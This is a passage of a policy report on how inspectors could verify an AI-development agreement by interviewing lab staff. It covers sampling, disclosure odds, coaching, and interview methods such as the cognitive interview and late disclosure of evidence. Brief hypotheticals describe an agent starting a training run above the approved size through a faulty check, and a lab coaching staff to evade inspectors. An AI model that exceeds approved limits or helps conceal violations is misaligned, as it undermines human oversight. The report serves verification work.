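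Höglinger and Jann's other dice game may be more relevant to inspectors than any of the indirect methods. Players had to roll a six on a digital die, and the website could obviously record the result. Only about 5% cheated, and about 70% of those admitted it when asked directly. These cheats may have differed from those in the private game, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a direct question can work well when people believe somebody could check the answer. Randomised response would be most useful for practices that nobody can check, such as approving without reading. Its result should prompt further investigation but should never be treated as a finding of breach. Even an accurate estimate of 40% would not show which runs went unread, or whether any of them was large enough to need approval.

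### Shortcuts that break nothing

A lab might reasonably object that these methods will turn up hundreds of harmless shortcuts, and that outsiders, especially from a rival state, will report them as violations. For example, staff who use a form every day may work around it because they know they have to enter the same information twice, but the person who wrote the form may find this alarming.

Inspectors can reduce the danger by focusing on the facts that matter under the agreement. At the invented lab, these are the size of the run, when it started, and whether a named person had approved it by then. A manager who approves small runs without reading the requests hasn't broken the agreement, because small runs need no approval. A researcher who uses a colleague's account with his knowledge may have broken a security policy, but the agreement doesn't specify whose account a run must use.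 It also doesn't require written approval, so a spoken "go ahead" from a manager who knows which run she is approving could satisfy it, though an inspector would find that harder to verify.

The critical incident technique helps here because the interviewer asks what led to the shortcut and what resulted. The ambulance study is a useful model because it treated departures from routine as adaptations that could succeed, rather than as faults to count. An inspector who hears why a team avoids the form may learn that it crashes on Fridays, which is a problem for the lab to fix. Stitt-Gohdes and colleagues advise interviewers not to show approval, surprise or shock at an answer. They also let interviewees check the transcript. A researcher who did so could correct an inspector who had written "bypassed approval" when she said "skipped the form".

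Treating every shortcut as an offence would also discourage staff from disclosing them. In aviation, fear of legal liability and punishment has kept people from explaining why errors happened. If one researcher gets into trouble for borrowing an account, her colleagues will probably describe only the official procedure in their own interviews.

Some shortcuts will remain hard to classify. The researcher who disguised her Friday run as a restart had her manager's spoken permission. If he knew it was a new run and roughly how large, a named person had approved it before it started, and the false label broke only the lab's own rules. If he thought she was restarting an old job, nobody had approved the run that took place. The inspector would have to ask him what he understood at the lift, preferably before he and the researcher had discussed it.

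## Choosing whom to interview among thousands of staff

The inspector who wants to know what a manager understood at the lift already has two names, but most inspections would start with none. At the invented lab, inspectors might have time to interview about 300 of the 3,000 staff. If the lab chose which 300, the inspectors would probably meet the people it trusts most. To choose for themselves, they need a reliable list of who works there.

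### Four incomplete lists

Such a list is called a sampling frame. However well inspectors choose from it, they can't pick someone who isn't on it.

Payroll is the obvious place to start because it covers everyone the lab employs, including people who never use the cluster. But it omits contractors, agency workers and the staff of any cloud company that runs the lab's chips, which can be a large gap. For example, OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 thanks Microsoft's cloud division for designing and managing the infrastructure, but apparently doesn't name the people who did so.

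A list of who has access to the cluster and the code will include many contractors. It will omit people who make decisions without logging in, such as an executive who tells a team to skip the approval form, and anyone who works through a colleague's account. Some of the listed accounts may not belong to a person.

Agent usage logs show who is closest to agent-driven research. They leave out the technician who replaces faulty chips, the lawyer who wrote the approval policy, and any manager who approves runs but doesn't use agents. Contractor lists fill some of these gaps, but they may name only the firm that maintains a data centre, not the people it sends.

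Inspectors could merge all four lists and remove the duplicates. They should also ask for versions from several dates in the period they are checking, since someone who resigned last month may be missing from all the current lists.

Labour auditors have already had to decide who counts as staff. *SAI Procedure 200 Supplement SA8000:2026 Interim (Bridging) Requirements* (Scott and Brookes, 2026) sets rules for auditing companies against SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions. Suppliers who operate on a company's site count as part of its workforce, and the standard also covers security guards, caterers, cleaners and agency temps. Auditors may not certify a single department, partly because staff move between departments. The same rule would stop a lab from offering inspectors only its training team.

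Unlike labour auditors, inspectors of AI labs would need to include managers in the pool from which they choose interviewees, because managers at the invented lab approve the runs. Sedex's *Minimum Requirements* (2026), the rulebook for another audit of working conditions, leaves managers out when it calculates how many workers to interview, and has auditors speak to managers separately.

### Testing a list that the lab supplies

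A lab with something to hide could leave people off the list or send impostors in their place. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for researchers' names in publications and on social media, and checking whether the lab reports a normal number of people in each kind of role. Inspectors can also ask interviewees questions that anyone in their job should be able to answer. A lab that sends a group of impostors also risks any one of them exposing the deception.

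Suppose the inspectors collect the names of 200 people who appear to work at the lab, without the lab's help, and 190 of them are on its staff list. If the 200 are representative, the list omits about 5% of the staff, or roughly 160 people. Some of the missing ten may have left the company without updating their profiles. But people on a secret project are less likely to publish or advertise their jobs, so the true gap could be larger.

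Inspectors can also use interviews to test whether the staff list is complete, and this doesn't depend on anyone's public profile. When a researcher describes a project, the inspector can ask who else worked on it and check that each name is on the list. One missing name may be a clerical error, but the lab would need to explain five from the same team.

### How many people might know

The number of interviews inspectors need depends mostly on the number of informed employees, meaning staff with firsthand knowledge of a given violation.

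If the violation were as large as secretly building a leading model, published credits would give a rough idea. Baker and colleagues counted the names in the contributor sections of three papers:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, without Microsoft) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies defined "contributor" differently, so these figures don't show that Gemini took four times as many people as GPT-4. The figures probably leave out some people who could report a violation, such as product staff, suppliers and the people who build and maintain data centres, while some contributors may not have known whether a model's training broke a rule. All three models date from before agents did much of the work.

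Far fewer people may be able to direct such a project. David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the hugely expensive computing a frontier model requires. This is one executive's opinion about who has a rare skill. If he is right, inspectors could interview everyone with that skill whom they could identify.

Inspectors could also approach some other specialists individually. A state that wanted to defeat the security features of AI chips would probably need hardware security researchers. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200.

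The frame would be much larger for a whole treaty. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI. The estimate could be as low as a few thousand if it covers only technical staff at the leading companies, or tens of millions if it covers every software engineer.

Fewer people would be needed to break the invented lab's approval rule than to build a model. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 staff know that large runs have been starting on a timer without anyone's approval. They include a few managers, the engineers who built the approval software and some of the researchers whose runs started this way.

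### The chance of reaching one of them

If inspectors choose n people at random from N staff, of whom K are informed, their chance of reaching at least one informed employee is:

chance = 1 − C(N−K, n) / C(N, n)

Inspectors could draw C(N, n) different groups of n people from N staff, and C(N−K, n) of those groups contain none of the K employees who know. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of missing every informed employee, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of reaching at least one.

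Consider a hypothetical lab with 3,000 staff, 30 of whom know something relevant. If inspectors choose interviewees at random, there is a 99% chance that the first is not one of the 30. After 100 interviews, the inspectors have a 64% chance of having reached at least one of them, and they need 284 interviews to raise that chance to 95%.

A violation that involves more people is much easier to find. If as many of the lab's staff knew about a secret model as contributed to GPT-4, 30 random interviews would give inspectors a 95% chance of speaking to at least one person who knew.

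Inspectors can also do far fewer interviews if they know which group to sample. Suppose 25 of the 30 employees who know about the timer belong to a known group of 300, such as everyone who can request or approve a large run. One person in twelve in that group knows about it, compared with one in a hundred across the lab. Inspectors would then need only 33 random interviews within the group for a 95% chance of reaching someone who knows.

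The formula also shows how much a false list can reduce the chance of reaching an informed employee. If the lab adds 1,000 people who know nothing, the chance that 284 interviews will reach at least one falls from 95% to 89%. If it instead leaves out 10 of the 30 informed employees, the chance falls to about 87%. If it leaves out all 30, inspectors won't reach any of them even by interviewing everyone on the list.

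### Random, stratified, record-led and referral selection

Inspectors can choose people in several ways, and a dishonest lab would respond to each differently.

| Method | What it is good at finding | How a lab could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Random: everyone on the list has the same chance | Practices that many people know about, and how common they are | Leave informed people off the list, or pad it with others |
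| Stratified: inspectors divide the list into groups and draw from each | Practices within one small team or shift | Give people misleading job titles, or move them before the draw |
| Record-led: inspectors pick people linked to unusual records | Witnesses to a particular run | Use shared accounts, or do the work where no log covers it |
| Referral: inspectors ask interviewees who else would know | Contractors, former staff and others missing from the lists | Tell staff to name only colleagues who will repeat the agreed story |

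A lab can't predict a random draw. Random selection also lets inspectors estimate how common a practice is across the lab, because the people selected don't differ systematically from the rest. But a random sample can easily miss a small team. If twelve people work the night shift on the cluster, a random sample of 284 has about a 30% chance of including none of them. With a stratified sample, the inspectors could choose to interview three people from that shift.

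Inspectors who use records to choose interviewees can start with the heaviest users of agents. According to OpenAI (2026), the heaviest tenth of its researchers each used more than ten times as much agent computing as the median researcher. These people would have a lot to describe, but heavy use isn't suspicious in itself, since someone who tests finished models all day could be the heaviest user in the company.

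Odd runs are a better lead. At the invented lab, inspectors might pick the owner of a restart that has no earlier run, or the approver of a request that went through exactly two hours after it arrived. This is probably the quickest way to find a witness to a particular violation, but it can't lead inspectors to a manager who only gives permission verbally.

Inspectors can find people who appear in no log, such as a contractor or someone who has since left, by asking each interviewee who else was there. But people tend to name colleagues they know well, so inspectors may spend a week interviewing one circle of friends. Naming a colleague is also risky if the employer can work out who gave the name.

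Random interviews help hide what inspectors suspect, which is a good reason to include some in any plan. If inspectors called in only the owners of odd runs and people whom others had named, the lab would learn from each invitation what the inspectors suspected. With fifty randomly chosen people among the interviewees, an invitation reveals much less. Baker and colleagues propose a further protection for whistleblowers that would also suit interviewees. The company would regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control, for visits of equal length, so it couldn't tell who had said more.

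Scher lists a less demanding arrangement in which a lab periodically submits statements from five or more employees in different divisions that no forbidden research is under way. If the lab chooses the five, it can pick people who know of no such research and will sign honestly. Even if inspectors chose them at random, the five would include at least one of the invented lab's 30 informed employees only about 5% of the time.

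### How many people existing inspections interview

Labour audits have fixed rules on how many workers to interview. Sedex requires at least 62 interviewees at a site with more than 2,000 workers, and suggests seeing 22 individually and 40 in eight groups of five. It recommends 75 interviewees for 3,001 to 5,000 workers and 135 for 15,001 to 20,000. Auditors at sites with more than 2,000 workers may also base the number on the square root of the workforce. For 3,000 workers that would be 55, so the minimum of 62 would apply.

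Sedex expects the 62 interviews to take about 14 hours. A group interview lasts at least 30 minutes, which can leave five people only about six minutes each. For inspectors of AI labs, the more basic problem with groups would be that anyone who disclosed a violation would do so in front of four colleagues.

The SA8000 rules use smaller samples. *SAAS Procedure 200* (Scott, 2020) requires auditors to check the files of 20 individually interviewed employees at a company of 2,001 to 3,000 people. The number rises to 25 for companies of up to 6,000, and to only 30 for a company of 20,000. In the highest-risk countries, auditors must also interview between two and ten workers away from the site. At every audit, they choose a representative number of people from each on-site subcontractor.

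US workplace-safety inspectors choose employees to interview mainly by where they work. After a death, injury or complaint, they normally seek to interview "one or more employees" from the area concerned, according to vLex's *Section 58 Employee Interviews* (2008). Inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) may question any employee in private, and J. J. Keller's *Is a company required to let OSHA privately interview an employee* (2025) notes that they may do so with non-managers even if the employer objects. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* says that inspections require judgment and can vary considerably with the circumstances.

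If inspectors used the labour auditors' sample sizes at the invented lab, they would probably miss all 30 informed employees. Twenty random interviews would reach at least one of them about 18% of the time, and 62 would do so about 47% of the time. These sample sizes work better for the problems labour auditors usually look for, which affect many workers at once. If a factory underpays one worker in ten, 20 random interviews would include an underpaid worker about 88% of the time.

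The rules on how to choose are more useful to AI inspectors than the numbers. Under Sedex's rules, only the auditor selects workers, and does so just before the interview to leave less time for coaching. The auditor chooses both from management's list and from people met on a tour of the site. The sample should be stratified by shift, pay grade and department. It can also include new employees, people who are not direct employees, and workers chosen because their records show a specific issue, such as disciplinary action.

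Scott has auditors hide the list of interviewees from management and use it to choose different people next time. Inspectors at the invented lab could interview 71 new people every quarter, or 284 a year. Keeping the list secret would be harder than at a factory, because the lab could check calendars, door records and idle computers to see who was away from their desk.

Refusals can also weaken a sample. National Law Review's *No. 3 of 10 Things Every Employer Should Know About OSHA* says that non-managerial employees may decline an OSHA interview or end it at any time. Sedex also lets workers refuse and tells auditors to replace those who do. Replacement restores the number of interviews, but not necessarily the chance of reaching an informed employee. If half of the 30 informed employees would refuse, and inspectors replaced anyone who did, 284 completed interviews would include an informed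 employee only 78% of the time. Inspectors should therefore record where refusals occur and ask why if most of one team declines.

### When people who know say nothing

The calculations so far count an inspection as successful once an inspector interviews an informed employee. But that person may lie, avoid the question or fail to see why it matters. The disclosure probability is the chance that an informed employee reveals the violation when interviewed.

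Suppose each of the 30 informed employees has a 20% chance of disclosing the violation if interviewed. Each has about a 9.5% chance of being among the 284 interviewees, and so about a 1.9% chance of revealing the violation. The chance that none of them reveals it is about 0.981^30, or 56%. The interviews therefore have only about a 44% chance of uncovering the violation, compared with 95% if every informed interviewee disclosed it.

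Raising that to 95% would take more than 1,400 random interviews, nearly half the company. Targeting would save even more work than before, because about 170 interviews within the known group of 300 would be enough. Interviewing all 300 would succeed 99.6% of the time.

Such a plan depends on the inspectors choosing the right group. A lab that could guess their choice would try to keep informed people out of that group. If inspectors hold 250 interviews within the group and 50 elsewhere, they have about a 99% chance of success when 25 of the 30 informed people are in the group, but only about an 11% chance when none are.

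The disclosure probability also determines what inspectors can conclude if nobody reports anything. If 200 of 1,000 labs like the invented one were breaking the rule, the chance of a violation at any one of them would be 20% before any interviews. With a disclosure probability of one in five, 284 interviews at each lab would expose about 87 of the 200 violators. Nobody would have disclosed anything at the other 913 labs, including 113 that were breaking the rule. Inspectors who hear nothing at a lab should therefore lower their estimate from 20% to about 12%.

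If every informed employee disclosed the violation, the interviews would expose about 190 of the 200 violators. The remaining 10 or so would make up about 1% of the 810 labs where no interviewee disclosed a violation. The table gives the results for other disclosure probabilities.

| Disclosure probability | Chance that 284 random interviews expose a violation | Chance of a violation if nobody discloses one |
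|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 1% |
| 70% | 87% | 3% |
| 20% | 44% | 12% |
| 10% | 25% | 16% |

Nobody has measured this probability at an AI lab. In Höglinger and Jann's dice games, about 10% of cheats admitted cheating in the private game and 70% in the one that the website could check. Lab staff would have far more to lose, but the probability could vary just as widely with the circumstances.

The starting figure of 20% is also invented. If the disclosure probability was one in five, inspectors who began at 50% would still be at about 36% after 284 interviews without a disclosure. The calculation also assumes that nobody at an honest lab falsely reports a violation. Baker and colleagues warn that paying whistleblowers could encourage false allegations, and suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the report.

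### Why coaching changes the calculation

The 44% figure is based on the assumption that informed employees decide independently whether to talk, so one employee's silence doesn't make the next less likely to speak. Coaching breaks this assumption because it gives many employees the same reason to stay silent.

Suppose a lab's lawyers brief all 30 informed employees on the same afternoon, with an 80% chance that nobody talks and a 20% chance that everyone does. The average disclosure probability is still 20%, but 284 random interviews would now expose the violation only about 19% of the time, instead of 44%. Interviewing more people would hardly help, since even speaking to everyone in the group of 300 would expose it only 20% of the time, instead of 99.6%.

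Silence is much stronger evidence against a violation when informed employees decide independently whether to disclose it. Suppose the inspectors interview all 300, nobody discloses anything, and the starting estimate was again 20%. The same 300 transcripts would lower the chance of a violation to about one in a thousand if informed employees decide independently, but only to about 17% if they all follow the same briefing.

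Real coaching would rarely work so completely, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between. It's also hard to coach a whole company about one secret, because telling all 3,000 employees not to mention the timer would create 2,970 new witnesses. The lab would more likely brief the people who already know, or advise everyone to keep their answers short.

Late selection makes it harder to prepare particular interviewees, but it can't stop a lab from briefing everyone with relevant knowledge before the inspectors arrive, and long notice makes that easier. Scott's rules give a company at least eight weeks' notice of the period in which a surveillance audit will fall, though not the exact day. Sedex recommends semi-announced or unannounced visits. Such precautions may not be enough, since the Clean Clothes Campaign, which campaigns for garment workers, says that coached worker interviews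 are very common in social audits and that auditors often lack the time or training to uncover fraud. The group is a critic of these audits, but its complaint is a good reason not to assume that labour auditors have solved the problem.

Inspectors can limit the effect of coaching by choosing people who are unlikely to have had the same briefing. A contractor's technician, a researcher who left in the spring and a manager in another country have different employers or bosses, and different things to lose. If none of them mentions a timer, that is better evidence that there isn't one than the silence of three people from the same team.

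### Fewer human witnesses

Agents could reduce the number of people who know about a violation. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that AI development may need fewer staff as it becomes more automated, which would make interviews and whistleblower programmes less effective. They argue, however, that even if AI did all the engineering, some people could remain to lead the organisation, build and maintain the data centres, and oversee how the company's AI systems are used, particularly if the rules require human oversight.

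The following table shows why the number matters. The last two columns assume that informed employees decide independently whether to disclose the violation, and that one in five does.

| Informed employees among 3,000 | Random interviews for a 95% chance of reaching one | Chance that 284 interviews expose the violation | Chance if inspectors interview everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 | 85% | Almost 100% |
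| 30 | 284 | 44% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 776 | 17% | 89% |
| 3 | 1,895 | 6% | 49% |

When only three people know, inspectors could interview the entire company and still fail about half the time. They could do better only by making those three more likely to talk.

Baker and colleagues are probably right that some people will remain, but they may not be good witnesses. Leaders who ordered a violation have the most to lose by admitting it, so the chance that they would disclose it could be well below one in five. Maintenance staff have less reason to lie, but they may know only that the chips were busy. A smaller workforce is easier for inspectors to cover, though. If a lab needed only 40 people to run its research, inspectors could interview them all several times a year.

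Baker and colleagues also suggest that the rules could require developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A lab that wanted to cheat would have to remove or skip this training, and whoever arranged that would become a human witness. The idea works only if the training is reliable and reports reach someone outside the lab.

Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, and perhaps all, of the research by the time any agreement comes into force. These systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers. However, governments could monitor them intensively and face fewer legal and moral objections than if they monitored people the same way. As agents take over the work, inspectors may therefore have to rely more on watching the agents and less on questioning staff.

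There may also be violations that no human knows about. Suppose an agent at the invented lab starts a run above the set size at 01:50, and a faulty check lets it through without approval. Until someone notices, inspectors could interview all 3,000 staff without learning of it. If the researcher reads about the run at breakfast and realises that nobody approved it, one employee could then tell inspectors about the violation.

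## Conducting interviews so that the answers can be tested

An inspector who reaches one of the invented lab's 30 informed employees may still learn little from the interview. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider interviews likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues are less sure. Much depends on how the inspector conducts them.

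### Why watching the witness is not enough

People are barely better than chance at telling lies from truth by watching and listening. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), the best known on the question. That meta-analysis put average accuracy at about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Such experiments typically use equal numbers of lies and truths. If only one interviewee in a hundred is lying, an inspector who believes everyone will be right 99% of the time but will miss every lie.

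Experience doesn't seem to help interviewers much in spotting lies. In *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005), 30 police officers questioned students, some of whom had taken part in a mock drug deal. The officers had served for almost 22 years on average and could ask whatever they liked. They judged 56.7% of the students correctly, and did exactly as well when they watched a colleague's interview on video. Liars tend to be a little tenser than honest people, but an honest employee facing a foreign inspector may be tense too.

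Scher suggests that governments fund research into better lie detection and use it to screen high-risk researchers and officials who might know of secret projects. The existing tool is the polygraph, which records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. The CIA and the NSA require it for all their personnel. But Scher says that science has not shown polygraph screening to be reliable, citing a 2003 report in which the US National Research Council did not endorse it.

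Screening is especially difficult because few of the people tested have anything to hide. Suppose all 3,000 employees of the invented lab take a test that flags 80% of liars and 10% of honest people. It would flag 24 of the 30 who are hiding the violation and 297 of the other 2,970, so more than nine in ten of those flagged would be honest. Scher argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Investigating 321 people is easier than investigating 3,000, but the six liars who passed might then escape attention.

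Baker and colleagues accept that much better lie detection could make interviews more reliable, but they don't recommend developing it because of the potential for abuse. The same technology would presumably work on dissidents too. Inspectors have safer options that test the content of a person's answers instead of her demeanor.

### The order of an interview

An interview designed for testing answers has four stages:

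1. **Scope.** The inspector explains which subjects the parties have agreed to discuss, which are off limits, and who will see the answers.
2. **Free account.** The employee describes what happened in her own words, without interruption.
3. **Specific questions.** The inspector fills in gaps and asks about possible explanations, without revealing what the records show.
4. **Documents.** The inspector shows her the relevant records and asks about any differences.

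If the inspector starts by showing the scheduler's log, a dishonest employee can fit her story to it, and an honest one may repeat the log's times as though she remembered them. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* warns that revealing too much evidence early often produces unreliable statements and can help liars be convincing.

### Helping people remember

Most interviewees will have nothing to hide but will have forgotten a lot. The psychologists Fisher and Geiselman devised the cognitive interview in the 1980s to help cooperative witnesses remember. *Adapting the Cognitive Interview for Victims of Sexual Assault* (Fisher, Hopper and colleagues, 2026) describes its techniques. The interviewer asks the witness to think back to what she saw, heard and thought at the time, perhaps with her eyes closed. The witness is also asked to go over the event several times in different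 ways and to report everything, however trivial, without guessing. The interviewer asks mostly open questions, doesn't interrupt, and follows the order in which the witness remembers things. The witness can also draw a sketch or a timeline.

At the invented lab, an inspector might ask a manager to picture where she was when a request arrived, what else was on her screen and what she was worried about that evening. She might then remember reading the request on her phone during a school concert, a detail that a question about "the approval process" would probably not have brought out.

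In the 120 to 140 laboratory experiments that have compared the cognitive interview with other methods, it almost always drew out considerably more information, and about the same share was correct. In one field study, experienced robbery detectives in Miami collected 50–60% more information after training in the method. Where investigators could compare witnesses' reports, 94.5% of the details matched after training and 93% before.

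A later study used archived interviews with 60 victims and witnesses of terrorist attacks in Israel. Security officers had interviewed each person twice. The second time, half had a cognitive interview and half had another standard one. The cognitive interviews produced an average of 42 new details, compared with 12 for the standard ones. Two senior investigators also rated the details from the cognitive interviews as more useful, without knowing which method had produced them.

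Fisher co-invented the technique and worked on both field studies, but other researchers found similar gains with police in England and France. Even at equal accuracy, a longer account contains more mistakes. If 90% of details are correct, a witness who gives 100 details makes 10 errors, and one who gives 160 makes 16.

Robberies and attacks are also easier to remember than one approval among forty. Two studies are closer to the situation an inspector would face. In *Testing the Cognitive Interview with Professional Interviewers* (2014), experienced interviewers learned more about recurring events with the cognitive interview than with the five-step method taught to US federal investigators. In *Interview Protocols to Facilitate Human Intelligence Sources' Recollections of Meetings*, memory prompts helped people report 70% more past family meetings than they recalled unaided.

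### Why inspectors show the records last

The strategic use of evidence is an interviewing method in which the investigator holds back what is already known until the person has given her account. It relies on the tendency of people who are lying to leave out awkward facts, or to deny them if they think nobody can prove them, whereas people with nothing to hide usually mention such facts freely.

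Hartwig tested when interviewers should reveal evidence, using 58 students. Some stole money from a briefcase in a shop, while others ran an innocent errand that also required them to touch the briefcase. The same evidence, fingerprints and witness sightings in the shop, therefore applied to both groups. Interviewers revealed it either at the start or at the end. Another 116 students watched the recordings and judged who was lying. They were right 61.7% of the time when the evidence came late, but only 42.9% when it came early, which is worse than guessing. Liars who heard the evidence first had worked it into their stories.

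In another experiment, 82 police trainees each questioned one mock suspect. Half had taken a course of about three hours on using evidence strategically. The trained half judged 85.4% of their suspects correctly (35 of 41), compared with 56.1% (23 of 41) for the untrained half.

The course taught trainees to ask about the evidence without disclosing it. For example, if a witness had seen a suspect's car near the crime, the trainee would first ask the suspect whether he owned a car, what it looked like, whether he had used it that day and where he had driven. A liar might deny having driven at all, while an honest suspect might explain that he had lent the car to his brother. He would have no reason to invent this explanation if he didn't know about the witness.

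Later research supports the basic idea. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, which pooled 52 studies of several kinds of consistency, found that liars contradicted the evidence more than truth-tellers did, by an average of 1.38 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen liar would contradict the evidence more than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 84% of the time.

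Inspectors could also reveal the evidence piece by piece. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that both late and gradual disclosure drew more contradictions from guilty suspects than early disclosure did, though it notes that small studies may have exaggerated some of the effects. *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies* (Polman, Luther and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 101 people playing guilty suspects, found that late disclosure produced more contradictions without affecting rapport, but didn't lead the suspects to volunteer more new information.

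The method may work less well at an AI lab. Hartwig's suspects didn't know what evidence the interviewer had, but a lab knows which records it has handed over and can brief its staff accordingly. Inspectors would have an advantage only if they had evidence from elsewhere, such as a former employee or a cloud company, or if the lab had supplied so many records that nobody could guess which one mattered.

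Another problem is that a manager might be describing an evening four months ago, whereas the students were describing something they had just done. She could contradict a log because she has forgotten what happened, or because the log is wrong. Even when the suspects' memories were fresh and the evidence was accurate, Hartwig's trained interviewers judged 15% of the honest suspects to be liars. An inspector should therefore treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further.

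### Details that somebody could check

In another method, the verifiability approach, the interviewer counts the details that could be checked. In theory, liars avoid such details because checking them could expose the lie. "I rang the cluster desk at about ten and spoke to whoever was on duty" is much easier to check than "I was at my desk all evening", because there should be a call record and a second witness.

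The evidence supports this, but the difference is modest. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) pooled 28 comparisons and found that truth-tellers gave more checkable details, by about half a standard deviation. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, a randomly chosen truth-teller would give more such details than a randomly chosen liar about 64% of the time. *The Verifiability Approach*, a separate meta-analysis by Palena, Caso and colleagues, covered 1,532 people and found a slightly smaller effect. The size of that effect depended partly on whether interviewers told people beforehand that checkable details matter, which is called an "information protocol".

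The 2021 analysis also found a smaller effect when people had an incentive to appear credible, as everyone at an inspected lab would. It calls for larger samples and independent replications.

A narrow agreement on what inspectors may ask could also distort the count of checkable details. An honest researcher might leave out a project's name because it is a trade secret, and then seem as vague as a liar. Inspectors would do better to follow up the checkable details than to score people on how many they give. If an employee gives none, the inspector can ask, "Who or what could confirm that?"

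### Coached staff and matching stories

If a lab has briefed several people on the same false story, inspectors should question them separately and as close together in time as possible, ideally at the same time in different rooms. Otherwise, the first interviewee can tell the others what the inspectors asked and which documents they showed.

The next step is to ask about details nobody would have thought to rehearse. Staff who falsely claim to have discussed a run at a meeting will have agreed on what they decided, but perhaps not on who arrived last or whether the manager joined by video. Liars are more likely to have prepared. In Hartwig's experiment with the trainees, 60.5% of liars had planned a strategy before the interview, compared with 37.5% of truth-tellers.

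Suppose three employees say they attended such a meeting. The inspector asks all three the same two unexpected questions, each with four equally plausible answers. If the meeting never happened and they have to guess, all three will agree on both answers only about 0.4% of the time. If it did happen, and each employee has a 90% chance of remembering each answer, all three will answer both questions correctly about 53% of the time.

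Agreement on unrehearsed details is therefore strong evidence that the three share a memory. Disagreement is much weaker evidence that they are lying, since honest witnesses would fail to match on at least one detail nearly half the time. The three could also agree because they are describing a real meeting from another day, so the inspector should include a question that ties the meeting to the date, such as what else was happening in the office.

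Asking the same person for her story twice is a weak test of whether she is lying. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* found that liars were as consistent as truth-tellers from one statement to the next. A liar can remember her previous answer and repeat it, though an unexpected question makes this harder. The evidence on consistency between members of a group was inconclusive. Liars who prepare together may match one another more closely than honest people do, or they may contradict one another by mistake.

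Inspectors should also compare the wording of different people's answers. If four researchers all say that the lab has "robust human sign-off at every material stage", they probably took the phrase from the same source, such as an old training slide, the approval policy, or an email the company's lawyers sent just before the inspection. The answers may still be true, but inspectors shouldn't count them as four independent confirmations, because all four researchers may be repeating a claim that none of them has checked.

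The inspector can ask each person where they first heard the phrase, and for an example of a "material stage" from last month. People who know the practice firsthand should give different examples in different words. If none of them can give an example, the inspector can tell only that they know the phrase, not whether the lab follows the practice.

### Trade secrets and the narrow question list

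Baker and colleagues propose narrow limits on what inspectors may ask or tell staff in interviews. Staff could describe a possible violation in general terms and suggest what to investigate, but could hand over models, data or code only through a secure system designed to keep them confidential. The company could ask its staff afterwards whether an inspector had pressed them for anything outside those limits.

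They also describe a way for an employee to check the lab's claims without showing them to the inspector. The lab loads its declarations, such as how it divided computing power among projects, onto a single computer. The employee reads the parts that concern her work and says whether they are accurate. A representative from each side stays in the room, but neither can see the screen. The inspector may copy only a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the files and changes if anyone alters them. The hash lets the inspector confirm that the employee saw the same declarations the lab made elsewhere.

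This would protect the company's secrets and, to some extent, the employee, since her employer can't see what she is reading. But the inspector would learn only what she chooses to say about the declarations, and a loyal accomplice would say they are correct.

A narrow list has costs too, as these examples from the invented lab show.

| Subject | What inspectors could ask | What the list would protect | What inspectors could miss |
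|---|---|---|---|
| A large run | Its size, when it started and who approved it | The training method | A forbidden method used in an approved run |
| An agent's permissions | Whether it could start the run alone | The researcher's instructions to it | An instruction to split large runs into small ones |
| A project team | Who worked on a declared run | Projects the lab hasn't declared | A secret project |

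A list like this suits the invented lab's approval rule, because the inspector can find out who approved a run without learning what it was for. It would work badly for the research restrictions in the MIRI draft, which prohibit certain subjects. Inspectors can hardly tell whether a researcher is working on a banned training method if they may not ask about training methods.

If the parties fix the exact wording of the questions, the lab can also rehearse answers with every employee, and inspectors can't follow up on something unexpected, such as a new run disguised as a restart. A better compromise would be to agree on permitted and prohibited subjects, then let inspectors ask any question about times, places and people within the permitted ones. An independent referee could settle disputes during the interview.

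Company lawyers create a similar difficulty. A lawyer can object when a question strays into trade secrets, but an employee is unlikely to expose her employer while its lawyer is listening. A lawyer who attends every interview will also learn which documents the inspectors have, and could warn later interviewees. It would be better to let employees bring their own lawyer, who owes no duty to the company and must keep the questions confidential. The company's lawyer would wait outside in case the referee needs to hear an objection.

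### A sample interview

Suppose a run above the set size started late on a Thursday from a researcher's account. The inspector has found a message that one of the researcher's agents sent at 22:40, asking whether it could "go bigger", and a reply from her account two minutes later that read "yes fine". The parties have agreed that inspectors may ask how runs start and who approves them, but not what the runs test.

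The inspector explains these limits and tells her she can decline any question about the research itself. He or she then says, "Take me through last Thursday, from when you sat down to when you stopped thinking about work. Please don't leave things out because they seem dull."

She says she set up her agents at about five, argued with a colleague about the office heating, went out to dinner and caught a late train home. On Friday morning, she found results from a larger run than she had expected and assumed her manager had approved it. She doesn't mention a message.

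An inspector asks a staff member how an agent can reach her when she is out. She says it can message her phone. She doesn't think any agent did so on Thursday, and says she would have been on the train at twenty to eleven. She is sure that nobody else answers messages from her account.

The inspector waits until then to show her the two messages. She reads them twice and says, "I thought it meant more problems. I didn't realise it wanted to train a bigger model."

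Her earlier answer was wrong, which is what the experiments would lead an inspector to expect from a liar. But someone who answers dozens of messages from agents a day could easily forget a reply she sent from a train. Because the inspector had already asked about her account, she can't easily claim now that somebody else replied. She has also offered an explanation that the inspector can test, since the rest of the agent's message may show what it was asking for.

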